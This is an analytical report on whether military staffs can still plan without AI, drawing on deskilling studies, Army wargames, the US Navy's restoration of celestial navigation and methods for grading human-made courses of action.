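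A larger staff is therefore not always more capable. But a War on the Rocks article points out that spare people help a headquarters survive a cut communications link or the loss of a section chief in mid-crisis. The article proposes trying smaller, AI-aided staffs at one headquarters first. If the Pentagon turned the AI off for some of the planning in that trial, it would learn whether the smaller staff could still finish in time.

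### Skill lost and skill never learned

Skill decay is the loss of an acquired skill through lack of use. The Missouri airmen who had not navigated by chart for years were at risk of it. An officer who joined a staff after AI tools arrived may never have learned to plan without them.

An officer who has lost a planning skill and one who never learned it can look identical in an exercise. Suppose a major and a captain both read the division's order without AI, and both miss the implied task of guiding the reconnaissance unit through the brigade's own minefields. If the major did this work unaided for ten years, a short refresher may be enough. The captain has only ever corrected a tool's list of tasks, so someone who still knows how to do the work must teach him from the beginning. An examiner can tell the two cases apart only with some record of what each officer could do earlier.

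The problem can also go unnoticed for years while a staff's older officers, who remember how to plan without software, make up for the others' lack of skill in each exercise. When they retire, the staff loses that ability, although no individual has got any worse. Just Security's *AI's Hidden National Security Cost*, by a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, predicts that future national security staff will have used generative AI at every stage from kindergarten to their first job.

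Officers who use AI to plan outside their own field are already at risk of not learning how to do the work. The artilleryman who played a supply planner in Chapa and Cantu's exercises may have produced a decent supply plan but learned little about how to make one.

Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, used the term *coup d'œil* for the capacity to take in a whole situation quickly. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue that commanders develop this capacity through practice and sustain it through experience, and that AI interferes with both. Their argument rests on Clausewitz's account of command, not on measurements of people before and after they used AI.

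### Doctors who went back to working without AI

The clearest measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel through a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI software to point out possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that this was the only study its search found with direct evidence of how clinicians perform without AI after exposure to it.

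The researchers looked back at procedures that 19 experienced doctors had carried out without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4 per cent) before and 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this drop of 6.0 percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, though the true drop could be much smaller. When the researchers adjusted for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31 per cent lower after the software arrived.

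The drop may have other causes. The researchers did not assign the software at random, and the patients may have differed between the two periods, particularly if doctors began to choose which cases to do without it. The season could also have affected the results. Even if the software did cause the drop, three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like. The doctors may have kept the skill but searched less hard because they were used to the software's help. In that case, a few days of unaided work might restore their attention, whereas retraining would help if they had forgotten the skill.

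A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, still calls the evidence on this question scarce, so much of the wider alarm rests on very few patients and doctors. Just Security, for example, supports its warning about the national security workforce with a finding that AI might "deskill" endoscopists, though it calls the study niche.

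### Learners who had AI from the start

Experiments on learners are better evidence about skills people never acquire than about skills they lose. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had professional software engineers learn a new programming library, a set of ready-made code, with or without AI. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), the engineers with AI did not finish the task significantly faster, and they scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz afterwards. The difference in quiz scores was 0.738 standard deviations. If scores in both groups followed a bell curve, an average engineer without AI would have beaten about 77 per cent of those with it.

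The same review describes trials with 1,222 participants in total, in which AI help improved people's immediate results but lowered their later unaided results by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. In a smaller experiment, 117 people wrote essays. Those who used ChatGPT scored significantly higher, but they showed no detectable gain in knowledge and monitored their own work less. Someone who graded only the essays would have thought that the AI group had learned more.

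But AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had AI during a study session did better on a test without it. The session alone raised scores by 1.02 standard deviations, and access to AI added roughly a quarter of that. A smaller gain remained a week later. When the researchers excluded students who broke the rules of the test, the effect was still between 0.15 and 0.27 standard deviations, depending on how they identified the rule-breakers. The students with AI learned more but did not rate their own knowledge any higher. If officers judge their own skill as inaccurately, a commander will not learn much by asking a staff whether it feels able to plan without AI.

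How people use the tool may explain some of the disagreement. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* summarises what appears to be the same student experiment, by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, and reports gains mostly among students who had the AI explain concepts. Students who had it write text lost their gains when they no longer had access to it. Shen and Tamkin's screen recordings showed a similar split between engineers who engaged with the material and those who delegated the work. In both studies, however, people chose how to use the AI. Those who asked for explanations may have been keener learners who would have done well anyway, so ordering every captain to do so might not produce the same benefit.

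Records from real practice show a comparable pattern over a longer period. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site with no enforced restriction on AI, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly. This was not true of users on the rosters of two elite international contests. Among recent entrants who reached the university-level contest, those whose practice had come to show more of these signs tended to do better without AI. The paper's explanation is that qualifying for such a contest selects for people who use AI to supplement their practice rather than replace it. These are correlations, and talent or motivation could account for some of them. Still, two programmers who submit equally good AI-assisted work can differ widely in skill, and so could two captains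 who hand in equally good mission analyses.

Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later scored better on measures of colonoscopy quality than conventionally trained ones. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so one or two able trainees could have produced the difference.

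### What is known about planners

The closest evidence on military planners comes from wargames at the US Army War College. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe the games in *AI Command and Staff* and call the evidence anecdotal. In July 2025, a team in a course for theatre army staffs played a game set in the Pacific. Because of earlier experiments, the organisers discouraged the team from using AI at first. Once the organisers allowed it, the players immediately asked Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran GPT-4o on a classified network, for solutions. Its plan looked valid but took no account of limited resources. The team noticed the flaw thirty minutes into play, but one member still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

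The team still had the skill to find the mistake. Its problem was anchoring, the tendency of an early answer to influence later thinking. Anchoring can ruin a plan even when every officer is able to make a better one, and turning the software off before planning starts would prevent it. Skill decay, by contrast, would show only after the software was turned off.

Earlier that month, Army strategists in their basic course had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. None of the students brought up Taiwan, and Donovan did not prompt them to. The AI probably did not cause the omission, since the exercise's lead facilitator said that student proposals had been leaving Taiwan out ever since it stopped being a popular topic in the news. The students' final proposal was also far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so they did not simply copy it. Neither event tested whether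 the officers' planning skill had faded, which would require comparing how well the same officers planned without AI before and after a period of using it.

Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), brought this worry to a wider audience in her essay *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military*, which Foreign Affairs published on 20 August 2026. According to CSET, the essay examines how growing use of AI could affect military decisions and human judgement as the Pentagon builds more capable systems into operations and training. Junior officers may never learn to do a task themselves if software already does it in the classroom.

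Probasco's research with Lauren Kahn and Ronnie Kinoshita, as War on the Rocks describes it, shows that a "human in the loop" gives little protection when a system's interface encourages people to defer to it. That is good reason to doubt that an officer will catch a working tool's mistakes, but it doesn't measure how well he would plan without the tool. If a staff's unaided ability shrank while its orders stayed good, the decline would be hard to spot from its daily output, and a senior former official told Defense One that monitoring of AI's effects on users may have been neglected because of the urgency of deployment.

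### From a clinic or a classroom to a headquarters

The Polish doctors, like Shen and Tamkin's engineers, did tasks that one person can complete. A military staff plans as a team, and a team can cover for a weak member. If the intelligence officer has forgotten how to judge a river crossing, the engineer may correct him in the war game. That protection weakens if everyone has handed the same step to the same software, because the whole staff gets out of practice at once. A researcher who worked on an Air Force Research Laboratory paper also told Defense One that language models tend towards a linear style of reasoning and can discourage experienced analysts from using the intuitive strategies that pick out rare exceptions. If everyone on a staff comes to reason the same way, they have fewer chances to catch an error. Teamwork also needs practice, and officers who receive a finished draft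 have less reason to argue over the map. A study of individuals cannot measure the resulting loss in teamwork.

Staffs also plan far less often than doctors perform colonoscopies. The 19 Polish doctors averaged about 76 unaided procedures each over the six months of the study. The brigade at Fort Polk wrote three full operations orders in a rotation for which it had spent a year preparing. Some staffs therefore have little unaided skill to lose, as the Army's complaints about planning before generative AI suggest. But each piece of practice also matters more. If a staff makes four full plans a year and AI drafts three of them, its officers go from practising every three months to once a year. Rare practice probably makes staffs more vulnerable than the doctors were, although the colonoscopy figures don't show by how much.

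Formal teaching should help. Officers learn the planning process in courses, where instructors can require them to do a mission analysis by hand before they see a machine's version. A staff that has forgotten the order of a war game can look up the steps in a printed manual, but it can't look up which enemy crossing site matters most. An officer who learned to plan unaided in a course at 30 may not do it again until a network fails when he is 38.

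The tasks also differ. Spotting a growth on a moving image takes a few seconds of sharp attention, whereas staff officers have hours to reason about a river and can ask colleagues. Learning a programming library seems closer to learning a planning method, but Shen and Tamkin tested people soon after a single task, and the student experiment followed its participants for a week. A staff posting lasts much longer. It is reasonable to expect officers who delegate most of their planning to get worse at it, or to learn it poorly in the first place, but nobody can responsibly use a percentage from a clinical study to estimate the loss.

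### The case for letting AI do more

Many people expect AI to improve officers' judgement by freeing them from drudgery. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes how AI can take over technical detail so that people spend more time on higher-level choices, such as whether an operation complies with the laws of war. Militaries have benefited from handing work to machines before. When an F/A-18 is catapulted off an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps his hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably and manual correction makes a crash more likely. Making pilots practise controlling the takeoff by hand to preserve the skill would be counterproductive.

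The brigade at Fort Polk divided its work in roughly this way. A staff that saves ten hours on paperwork could use them to compare another course of action, or to plan a second operation for practice. Its officers might then get more experience of making choices than their predecessors did, and become better planners even without the software. The student experiment gives this view some support, since AI helped those students learn.

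Kahn says AI shifts people to higher-level work "in a perfect world", but she warns that people also tend to trust automated systems too much, even against contrary evidence. AI may not free up time, either. The engineers in Shen and Tamkin's study learned less with AI and saved no significant time. Where AI does save hours, a commander has to protect that time for thinking, or other work will fill it.

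People can learn judgment through drudgery, such as working out march times by hand. Just Security cites researchers who warn that if people hand routine thinking to AI, high-stakes situations may become their only chance to exercise that judgment. If software has written all of a captain's routine orders, the first order he drafts alone might be for a real battle. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend thinking about a problem before consulting the AI, and working without it whenever it begins to weaken the staff's understanding of the plan. Kahn thinks militaries are unusually well placed to enforce these habits because they control how their people train.

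Staffs do not need to preserve every old skill. Just Security suggests working out in advance which ones people can safely do without. Formatting an operations order is a good candidate, because a printed template can replace the software in an outage. The case for giving up march-time calculation is weaker, because a table can supply the arithmetic but somebody still has to notice that the road is flooded. Recognising an implied task, or seeing that the whole defence depends on one bridge, has no printed substitute and takes years to learn, so a staff that gave it up could not recover it during a crisis. Such choices are easy to get wrong, because a skill seems most dispensable while the technology that replaced it is working well. The US Navy let celestial navigation (finding a ship's position from the sun and stars) lapse in this way and later had to bring it back.

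## The US Navy's return to celestial navigation

The US Navy cut most of its teaching of celestial navigation once satellite navigation was working, began to restore some of it in 2011, and has since let a few ships cross open ocean without GPS. This is a natural precedent for staffs that may have to plan without AI, but popular accounts tend to combine several events and can make a short course for students sound as if the fleet had regained the skill.

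### Two sets of dates

The Naval Academy in Annapolis and the fleet's own schools stopped teaching celestial navigation at different times. The Academy educates future officers, and the fleet's schools train the people who run ships.

Students at the Naval Academy took a full course in celestial navigation until 1998, according to the Associated Press' *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*. A curriculum review that began in 1996 had judged the course outdated. The superintendent consulted ship commanders, cut the course and added lessons on computer navigation. Some teaching of the subject continued for a few more years. Arneson's *Charting a New Course* (2015), a Navy article, gives 2006 as the year the Academy removed the subject. The full course probably ended in 1998 and the last lessons in 2006, but the Associated Press doesn't date the last lessons and Arneson doesn't mention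 the earlier cut.

The Navy ended all celestial training in the fleet in 2006. It resumed training for ships' navigators and assistant navigators in 2011, a spokeswoman told the magazine *Ocean Navigator*. The Academy restarted its lessons only in the summer of 2015. The Navy was then still writing a course for quartermasters, the enlisted sailors who plot the ship's position, and expected to finish it in 2016. Basic celestial topics returned for quartermasters and junior officers in 2017, according to *Ships Must Practice Celestial Navigation* (O'Donnell and Chlaupek, 2025).

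The Navy had dropped celestial navigation partly to save time. Officers had to learn the Voyage Management System, an electronic chart that tracks the ship, and "we don't have infinite training time available", the admiral in charge of training said in Michigan Public's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers*. Accounts differ on why the subject came back. The Associated Press attributed the Academy's decision to the threat of cyberattacks. A Navy spokeswoman denied that this fear had played any part, according to HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars*, although the officer teaching the class gave it as one reason. The admiral also wanted officers to understand the basics well enough not to follow a screen blindly.

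Dropping the course was defensible. When the Academy brought the lessons back, GPS had never been shut off. Lieutenant Commander Ryan Rogers, who taught navigation at the Academy, had spent two weeks studying the stars in 2004 before joining a cruiser, and he never needed a sextant aboard. But his colleague Lieutenant Alex Reardon was on a ship that lost all power when its generators flooded. He told HeraldNet that it was "a little bit scary" to be there without feeling comfortable with celestial navigation.

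### How a sextant fix works

At any moment, each star is directly above one spot on the Earth, and a nautical almanac lists its location. A sailor at that spot would see the star 90 degrees above the horizon. For every degree lower that the star appears, the sailor is 60 nautical miles further from the spot. A sextant measures this height with mirrors and a sliding arm. If the star is 50 degrees above the horizon, the ship is somewhere on a circle around the spot with a radius of 40 degrees, or 2,400 nautical miles. A second star gives a second circle, which crosses the first at two points, and the navigator usually knows the ship's rough position well enough to rule one out. A third star gives a check. With perfect measurements, all three circles would meet at a point, but in practice they form a small triangle, and the navigator plots the ship in the middle of it, as DVIDS's *Written in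 the Stars* describes. An error of a sixtieth of a degree in the height shifts the edge of a circle by one nautical mile. A clock error of four seconds can shift the position by about as much.

Rogers said a skilled navigator can fix a ship's position to within 1.5 miles. Reardon said even a skilled navigator may be off by several miles, whereas GPS is accurate to within yards. Navigators take star sights around dawn and dusk, when they can see both the stars and the horizon, and use the sun by day. Clouds can prevent both kinds of sighting.

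### Three hours at Annapolis, 26 at Newport

The Academy restored three hours of instruction in celestial navigation, within a broader course that concentrates on GPS, radar, tides and voyage planning. Midshipmen learned the theory through slides, homework and tests, but an Academy spokeswoman told Ocean Navigator that "they do not learn to use the sextant". Nearly 600 midshipmen a year got more practice on summer cruises aboard training vessels, where they saw what a day's navigation involves.

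The Academy's lessons made the news, but the Surface Warfare school in Newport, Rhode Island, gave commissioned officers almost nine times as much instruction, 26 hours. These were the officers who would have to find a ship's position. They practised with the sextant, worked out positions from their sights and used the sun to find errors in the ship's compass.

Even a thorough course does not fully prepare sailors for celestial navigation at sea. In *Celestial Navigation on USS Patriot (MCM 7)* (Fairbanks, 2020), the navigator of a mine countermeasures ship explains that instructors at navigation school give students the sextant readings, which the students type into STELLA, a program that calculates the position. At sea he had to take the readings himself, and the results were not always as neat. Sailors can also learn without a course. *USS Bonhomme Richard sailors navigate by the stars*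 (Naval Today) reports that quartermasters on that ship who had never studied the subject in a conventional classroom learned it from a more experienced shipmate. What the schools taught in a given year is therefore a poor guide to which ships could have navigated without GPS.

The Navy has since lengthened the Newport course for navigators and their assistants from five weeks in 2025 to seven, according to the Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet* (2026). An instructor credited the change with a 17 per cent rise in graduation and pass rates among enlisted students. The course also covers electronic charts, radar fixes and running a bridge team, so the rise doesn't show how well graduates use a sextant.

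### What the rules require

Since 2015 the Navy's navigation manual for surface ships has required each ship to complete a daily set of celestial observations and calculations, called a "Day's Work in Navigation". O'Donnell, who supervises the Newport course, has asked more than 1,000 of his students whether they had ever done one. Fewer than half said yes, and most admitted that celestial navigation was the first part of the job they dropped when paperwork piled up. His students are not a random sample of the fleet, but they are the people most likely to have done the work. In 2020 the Patriot's captain said that sailors rarely practised celestial navigation at sea.

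By 2026 the commander of the Navy's surface forces had also ordered all ships to practise celestial navigation during open-ocean transits. The Department of War's article does not specify who checks compliance or how accurate the fixes must be. O'Donnell and Chlaupek want captains to have navigators hand in the previous day's checklist with the ship's noon reports. The checklist would show whether the crew had done the work, but an accurate position would be stronger evidence of their skill.

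The Coast Guard had a similar gap between rule and practice. Its standards required the largest classes of cutter to stay proficient in celestial navigation. Yet a 2017 article in *Proceedings*, the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine, said that most sextants "receive more attention from annual property inventories than from watch officers". This was an experienced observer's remark rather than a count. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Navigation Standards Manual* (2020) kept the requirement for most large cutters and some buoy tenders, and made each ship's command responsible for maintaining the skill.

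### Ships that tried it

Several ships have gone further and crossed open water by the stars. In September 2016 the destroyer USS Benfold sailed 1,341 miles from Yokosuka in Japan to Guam without GPS or its inertial navigation system, which estimates position from the ship's own motion. The crew allowed themselves a watch and a pocket calculator. The ship was never more than four miles off its planned track, according to its captain, Harts, in *CELNAV US Merchant Marine Cadets Help Navy Knock Rust Off Sextants*. Harts admits that he was too rusty to teach celestial navigation himself. He relied on his quartermasters and four visiting midshipmen from the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching it. The voyage therefore shows what the ship could do with the midshipmen's help, which might not have been available a month later.

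The Patriot sailed 1,100 miles off western Japan in July 2020. Its crew took sights by sextant but used STELLA software for the calculations and a digital chart for the plot. Overcast skies sometimes forced them to estimate their position from course and speed alone, and they returned to normal methods for the crowded approach to port. Fairbanks reports that they succeeded but does not say how accurate their positions were.

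The amphibious assault ship USS Essex carried out the hardest test in February 2022, when it sailed more than 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii to San Diego. Its navigator, Caroline Stanton (now Chlaupek), ruled out GPS, electronic charts and STELLA. She and O'Donnell, who had come aboard for the voyage, worked out the sights by hand, which took three to four hours a day. Sailors in the combat information centre, a separate compartment, silently followed the ship on GPS and had orders to step in if it strayed 10 nautical miles from its track.

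O'Donnell and Chlaupek write that the ship was five miles off at worst, on the first day, and within two miles for the rest of the trip. The crew had to get used to going about 12 hours each night without a fix, and twice went more than 15 hours because of cloud. At 16 knots, a ship steering one degree off course for 12 hours ends up more than three nautical miles to one side, and nobody on the bridge would know until they took a fix from the morning stars.

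The hidden GPS record makes this much better evidence than a crew's own report that the voyage went well, but the record was not perfectly hidden. The quartermaster on watch, who kept one of the two paper plots, also had to copy the GPS coordinates into the ship's log, with instructions to look at nothing else on the display. Both published accounts also come from people with a stake in the result. O'Donnell and Chlaupek ran the voyage, and the U.S. Navy's *Stars Guide Essex Home* is a publicity piece built on interviews with them. The two accounts differ on whether the voyage lasted five days or six.

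The bigger limitation is that the Essex was unusually well prepared. Stanton had trained the bridge crew since joining the ship, and they had practiced plotting on two earlier ocean crossings and compared their results with GPS. She proposed the voyage herself and thought that most captains would have refused. The destroyer USS Porter made a similar Atlantic crossing in June 2023, again after its navigator and senior quartermaster had expressed interest. These voyages show that a prepared Navy crew with an expert aboard can still cross an ocean by the stars, but they provide little evidence of how an average ship would manage if it lost satellite navigation unexpectedly and its navigator had not used a sextant since training at Newport.

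### From a fix to a plan

Someone aboard the Essex could read the ship's true position off a screen at any moment, but a plan for defending a river has no correct answer to check it against. If the brigade fights at the water's edge and loses, the other course of action might still have gone worse. Some parts of the plan can be checked, however. Controllers can time the reserve's drive to the northern bridge, or compare the staff's list of tasks with one that the controllers drew up beforehand. For those parts, they could do as the Essex did and keep the right answer hidden from the staff, intervening only if the error passed a limit agreed in advance. Someone would still have to judge the choice between the two ways of fighting.

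One trained person can also take a sight, do the sums and mark the chart. The voyages needed many more people to steer, keep the plots and stand watch, but on the Essex the calculations still depended on two experts. A staff can't rely on one or two experts in this way, because even a brilliant plans officer needs an engineer to judge whether a riverbank will support a tank. Testing the best planner would therefore reveal less about a staff than testing the navigator reveals about a ship.

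A poor option from an AI may look as finished as a good one. Crews usually notice when GPS fails, but some navigation failures are also easy to miss. The *Proceedings* article warns that some electronic charts switch to estimating the ship's position when they lose the satellite signal. Unless the crew has set the right alarms, the ship's symbol keeps moving across the screen without any warning. Investigators blamed the 1995 grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty on its officers' overreliance on automation and found that the second officer had missed several signs that the ship was off course.

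A sextant helps when satellite navigation fails, because it doesn't depend on satellites. It would have been little use to the minesweeper USS Guardian, which hit a reef in the Philippines in 2013 partly because its digital chart showed the reef in the wrong place. The crew could have fixed their position perfectly by the stars, marked it on the same chart and still hit the reef. To avoid it, they needed to heed the lighthouses. Similarly, a staff that plans by hand can still go wrong if it starts from a false gauge reading.

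The Navy could also draw on the Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching celestial navigation. One of the academy's instructors shared materials when Annapolis rebuilt its lessons, and its midshipmen helped the Benfold find Guam. A private foundation had kept in touch with the old teachers in case of a national emergency, but it disbanded in 2002, and its founder told the Associated Press that the teachers had since died. Armies should not count on similar help, because if they bring AI into every staff course at once, they may have no school that still teaches planning without it.

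Restoring a course in celestial navigation is also much easier than showing that a ship's crew can navigate that way. An army could put unaided planning back in the curriculum next year by adding three hours of it at its staff college, but its commanders would know no more than before about whether their staffs could issue an order by hour 24. To find out, the army would have to test working brigades without their AI tools, including some brigades that had not volunteered.

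## Measuring the speed and quality of options made without AI

An army testing a working brigade without its AI has to decide what counts as doing well. A controller can record when the staff presents its options, but that time is of little use until someone has checked that the options would work and decided how soon the commander needed them.

### Five tests for a course of action

US planners screen each course of action before analysing it. The Marine Corps Association's *Marine Corps Planning Web* summarises the five tests in one line each. A course of action is suitable if it accomplishes the task and its purpose, feasible if the force can carry it out with the available time, space and resources, acceptable if the result justifies the sacrifice, complete if it addresses all the tasks, and distinguishable if it differs from the others. An Army teaching text on the Federation of American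 Scientists website lists the same tests and adds that a suitable course of action must comply with the commander's guidance.

Falling back to better ground ten kilometres west of the river might save the brigade, but it would be unsuitable because the division ordered the brigade to defend the river. A plan that relies on the reserve to meet the enemy's first tanks at the northern bridge is not feasible, because the tanks would be across before the reserve arrived. A plan is incomplete if it provides no guides for the reconnaissance unit returning through the minefields. Two plans that differ only in which battalion holds the left are barely distinguishable. Acceptability is harder to establish. Losing a third of the reserve to hold the line may be acceptable, unless the division needs the same brigade to attack two days later.

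Controllers can count many of the errors in a plan without judging its tactics, using a map, a march table and a list of tasks drawn up before the exercise. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (Ground, Kott and Budd, 2016) lists common mistakes in analysis done by hand, such as leaving resources unused, assigning support from units that are out of range, and overcommitting resources. It also reports that officers who planned continuous drone coverage generally underestimated the time drones spend on refuelling and maintenance. A drone that watches a crossing for two hours and then needs two hours to fly back, refuel and return covers it only half the time.

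### Surprise and range

An option that barely works passes the five tests just as a robust one does. Suppose both of the brigade's options depend on the river staying too high for tanks to ford. Both may pass, but both will fail if the water drops. An examiner can look for this weakness by changing one assumption and checking which options still work.

The tests also don't measure whether the enemy could predict the options. A brigade that defends every river at the water's edge could pass all five each time, and an opponent who had studied it would know where to aim his artillery. To measure surprise, controllers could ask the officers playing the enemy to write down what they expect the brigade to do before seeing the option set, then count the options they failed to predict. They should count only options that have passed screening, because a bad option, such as leaving both bridges intact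 and unguarded, would also be unexpected.

Three plans can be distinguishable from one another and still give the commander little choice. Researchers in engineering design have a fuller way of scoring a set of ideas, which Shah and colleagues proposed in 2003. It measures the set's quantity, quality (how well the ideas meet the requirements), novelty (how unusual each idea is) and variety (how much of the range of possible solutions the set covers).

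Variety is probably the most useful additional measure for a commander. The brigade's main choice is whether to fight at the water or let part of the enemy across and attack it there. Smaller choices follow, such as when to release the reserve and which battalion goes where. Three options that all fight at the water and differ only in where they place battalions score higher on quantity but lower on variety than two options that differ on the main choice. An examiner could draw the choices as a tree before the exercise, with the main choice at the top, and record the level at which the staff's options first differ.

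Evaluators can judge whether an option is novel only by comparing it with other staffs' options for the same scenario. If ten staffs plan to defend the same river and only one thinks of letting the enemy cross, that idea is novel among them. An army could collect plans for comparison by reusing a scenario, although later staffs might hear about earlier answers. A novel option won't necessarily surprise the enemy, since an idea that nine other American staffs missed may be routine in the enemy's own doctrine.

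AI can produce far more options than a commander could compare. In an Air Force trial in 2025, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. AI can also make documents longer. Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) reports that intelligence and executive summaries in a staff-college exercise had rarely exceeded three pages but averaged 20 once a language model helped to write them, and it warns of "voluminous but shallow products". An examiner comparing a human-only option set with an AI-aided one should therefore score only the few options that the commander would see.

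### Grading plans blind

Someone still has to judge how good the surviving options are, and judges who know that a staff worked without AI may be lenient with it or expect it to fail. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes an older experiment that shows one way to avoid this bias. It tested CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, whose development began in 1996.

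CADET runs on rules taken from military experts, not on a language model. An officer enters a rough course of action, typically two to twenty main tasks. In about 20 seconds, the program expands it into a schedule of up to 500 actions, with routes, supplies and expected losses. For each action, it works out a likely enemy reaction and a way to counter it, as officers do in a war game. The result is a synchronisation matrix, a table with time periods across the top and functions such as manoeuvre, intelligence and logistics down the side.

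The researchers found the matrices that staffs had written by hand for five brigade attacks in past Army exercises. They ran CADET on the same five courses of action, and a retired officer changed or deleted no more than 2 or 3 per cent of the entries. They then made two versions of every matrix, one in its original style and one imitating the other source. For the imitations, they corrected the spelling and made the abbreviations uniform in the staffs' matrices, and added some spelling mistakes and inconsistent terms to CADET's, without changing the content.

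This gave 20 packages. Nine officers, mostly serving Army and Marine colonels and lieutenant colonels, each received four at random, no two from the same scenario. Nobody told them how the plans had been made. They graded each plan from 1 to 10 for correctness and feasibility, and again for completeness and thoroughness, then compared it with the plans they usually saw. A 5 meant the plan was typical of current practice.

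CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the staffs' plans 4.4, with a standard deviation of about 2. Ground and colleagues report that CADET scored higher in two scenarios, lower in two and the same in one. The papers conclude that the tool saved time without loss of quality, but the sample is too small to establish that. If every judge returned all four packages, there were about 18 scores for each kind of plan. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference then runs from about 1.5 points in the staffs' favour to 1.1 points in CADET's, so the comparison could have missed a real difference of a whole point in either direction.

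Presentation may have affected the scores more than whether people or the program wrote the plans. The staffs' plans averaged 3.9 in their original style and 4.4 across both styles, so the tidied versions must have averaged about 4.9 if the judges read equal numbers of each. Correcting the spelling and abbreviations would then have added about a point, five times the gap between the people and the program. With only about nine readings of each version, this could be chance. There is still good reason to put all the plans in an audit into one format, especially since a staff using whiteboards will hand in rougher work than a staff using software.

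Even in a common format, a plan can be hard to judge without an explanation. The experimenters found that officers had trouble following a CADET matrix even when its layout was conventional, and suggested that such a table works best as shorthand for its author's thinking. A judge who reads a human-only plan without an explanation may likewise mark down something that the plans officer could have explained in a minute. Letting the staff brief the judges would help, but would probably reveal whether the staff had used AI. A short written explanation, edited into the same style for every staff, is a reasonable compromise.

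The saving in time also rests on an estimate. The researchers had no record of how long the original staffs took, but people familiar with similar exercises estimated that four or five officers would work for three or four hours, or about 16 person-hours a plan. CADET's plans took about 0.4 person-hours, counting the program's run and the retired officer's editing but not the entry of the initial sketch. The tool therefore used about one-fortieth of the labour, but it was only about ten times faster by the clock because the officers on a staff work at the same time. A commander needs the labour figure to decide how many planners to keep and the clock figure to judge whether a brigade can meet a deadline.

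CADET started from a course of action that people had already devised, so the experiment compared only ways of working out an option's details. Some experienced planners had told the researchers that a computer's plans would be predictable to an enemy, but none of the three grades measured predictability. A later trial at Fort Leavenworth tested this concern more directly. One team of eight officers went through a full cycle of brigade decision-making by hand, and another did so with CADET and other aids. Kott and colleagues report that the team with the tools worked much faster, that the quality was comparable, and that they found no evidence that the aids encouraged planning by the book. But only one team tried each method, so one gifted officer could have hidden a difference between the methods or created one.

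### A viability score at Nellis

The Air Force trials at Nellis used a simpler measure of quality, the percentage of options that evaluators considered viable. The trials are part of a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the third, in September 2025, evaluators considered 97 per cent of the software's options viable, compared with 48 per cent of those made by people.

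According to War on the Rocks, an option counted as viable if it could work given constraints such as fuel and the make-up of the force. This standard is close to the doctrinal test of feasibility. It doesn't cover whether the enemy would see the option coming, whether the options differed much, or whether a commander would have chosen any of them.

A commander who will carry out only one plan is more likely to have a usable one than the figure of 48 per cent viable options suggests. In the second sprint, human staff produced three options in about 16 minutes. If a crew produces three options, each with a 48 per cent chance of being viable, and failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.52 × 0.52 × 0.52, or about 14 per cent. The crew would then have at least one workable option 86 per cent of the time. Failures often would not be independent, because a crew that misread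 the fuel table could get all three options wrong. The crew would also need to recognise which option worked.

The comparison was also between the best of several tools and people's typical performance. Henley writes in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that six companies and one Air Force team brought software, but gives a viability rate only for the best tool. The average tool may have done much worse than that, and the best human crew may have done much better than the typical one.

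In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the trial, described other disadvantages the people had. The organisers deliberately gave them problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a broken-down, drifting Navy vessel, and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews were used to classified networks with real performance data but had to work with unclassified stand-ins. Their 48 per cent measures how people performed unfamiliar work in a hurry and would be a poor baseline for a trained staff planning its usual kind of operation.

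Both the people and the tools received about 20 pages of documents, from the commander's intent to spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. The company behind the best tool had prepared this material for its software, while the people had to read it, and Ohlund said that they often forgot or misremembered it under pressure. Clean tables might have helped them too. No published account gives the time the company spent on this preparation, but a fair comparison of speed would include it. A headquarters in battle receives disordered reports, which someone has to organize before the software can produce options in under a minute.

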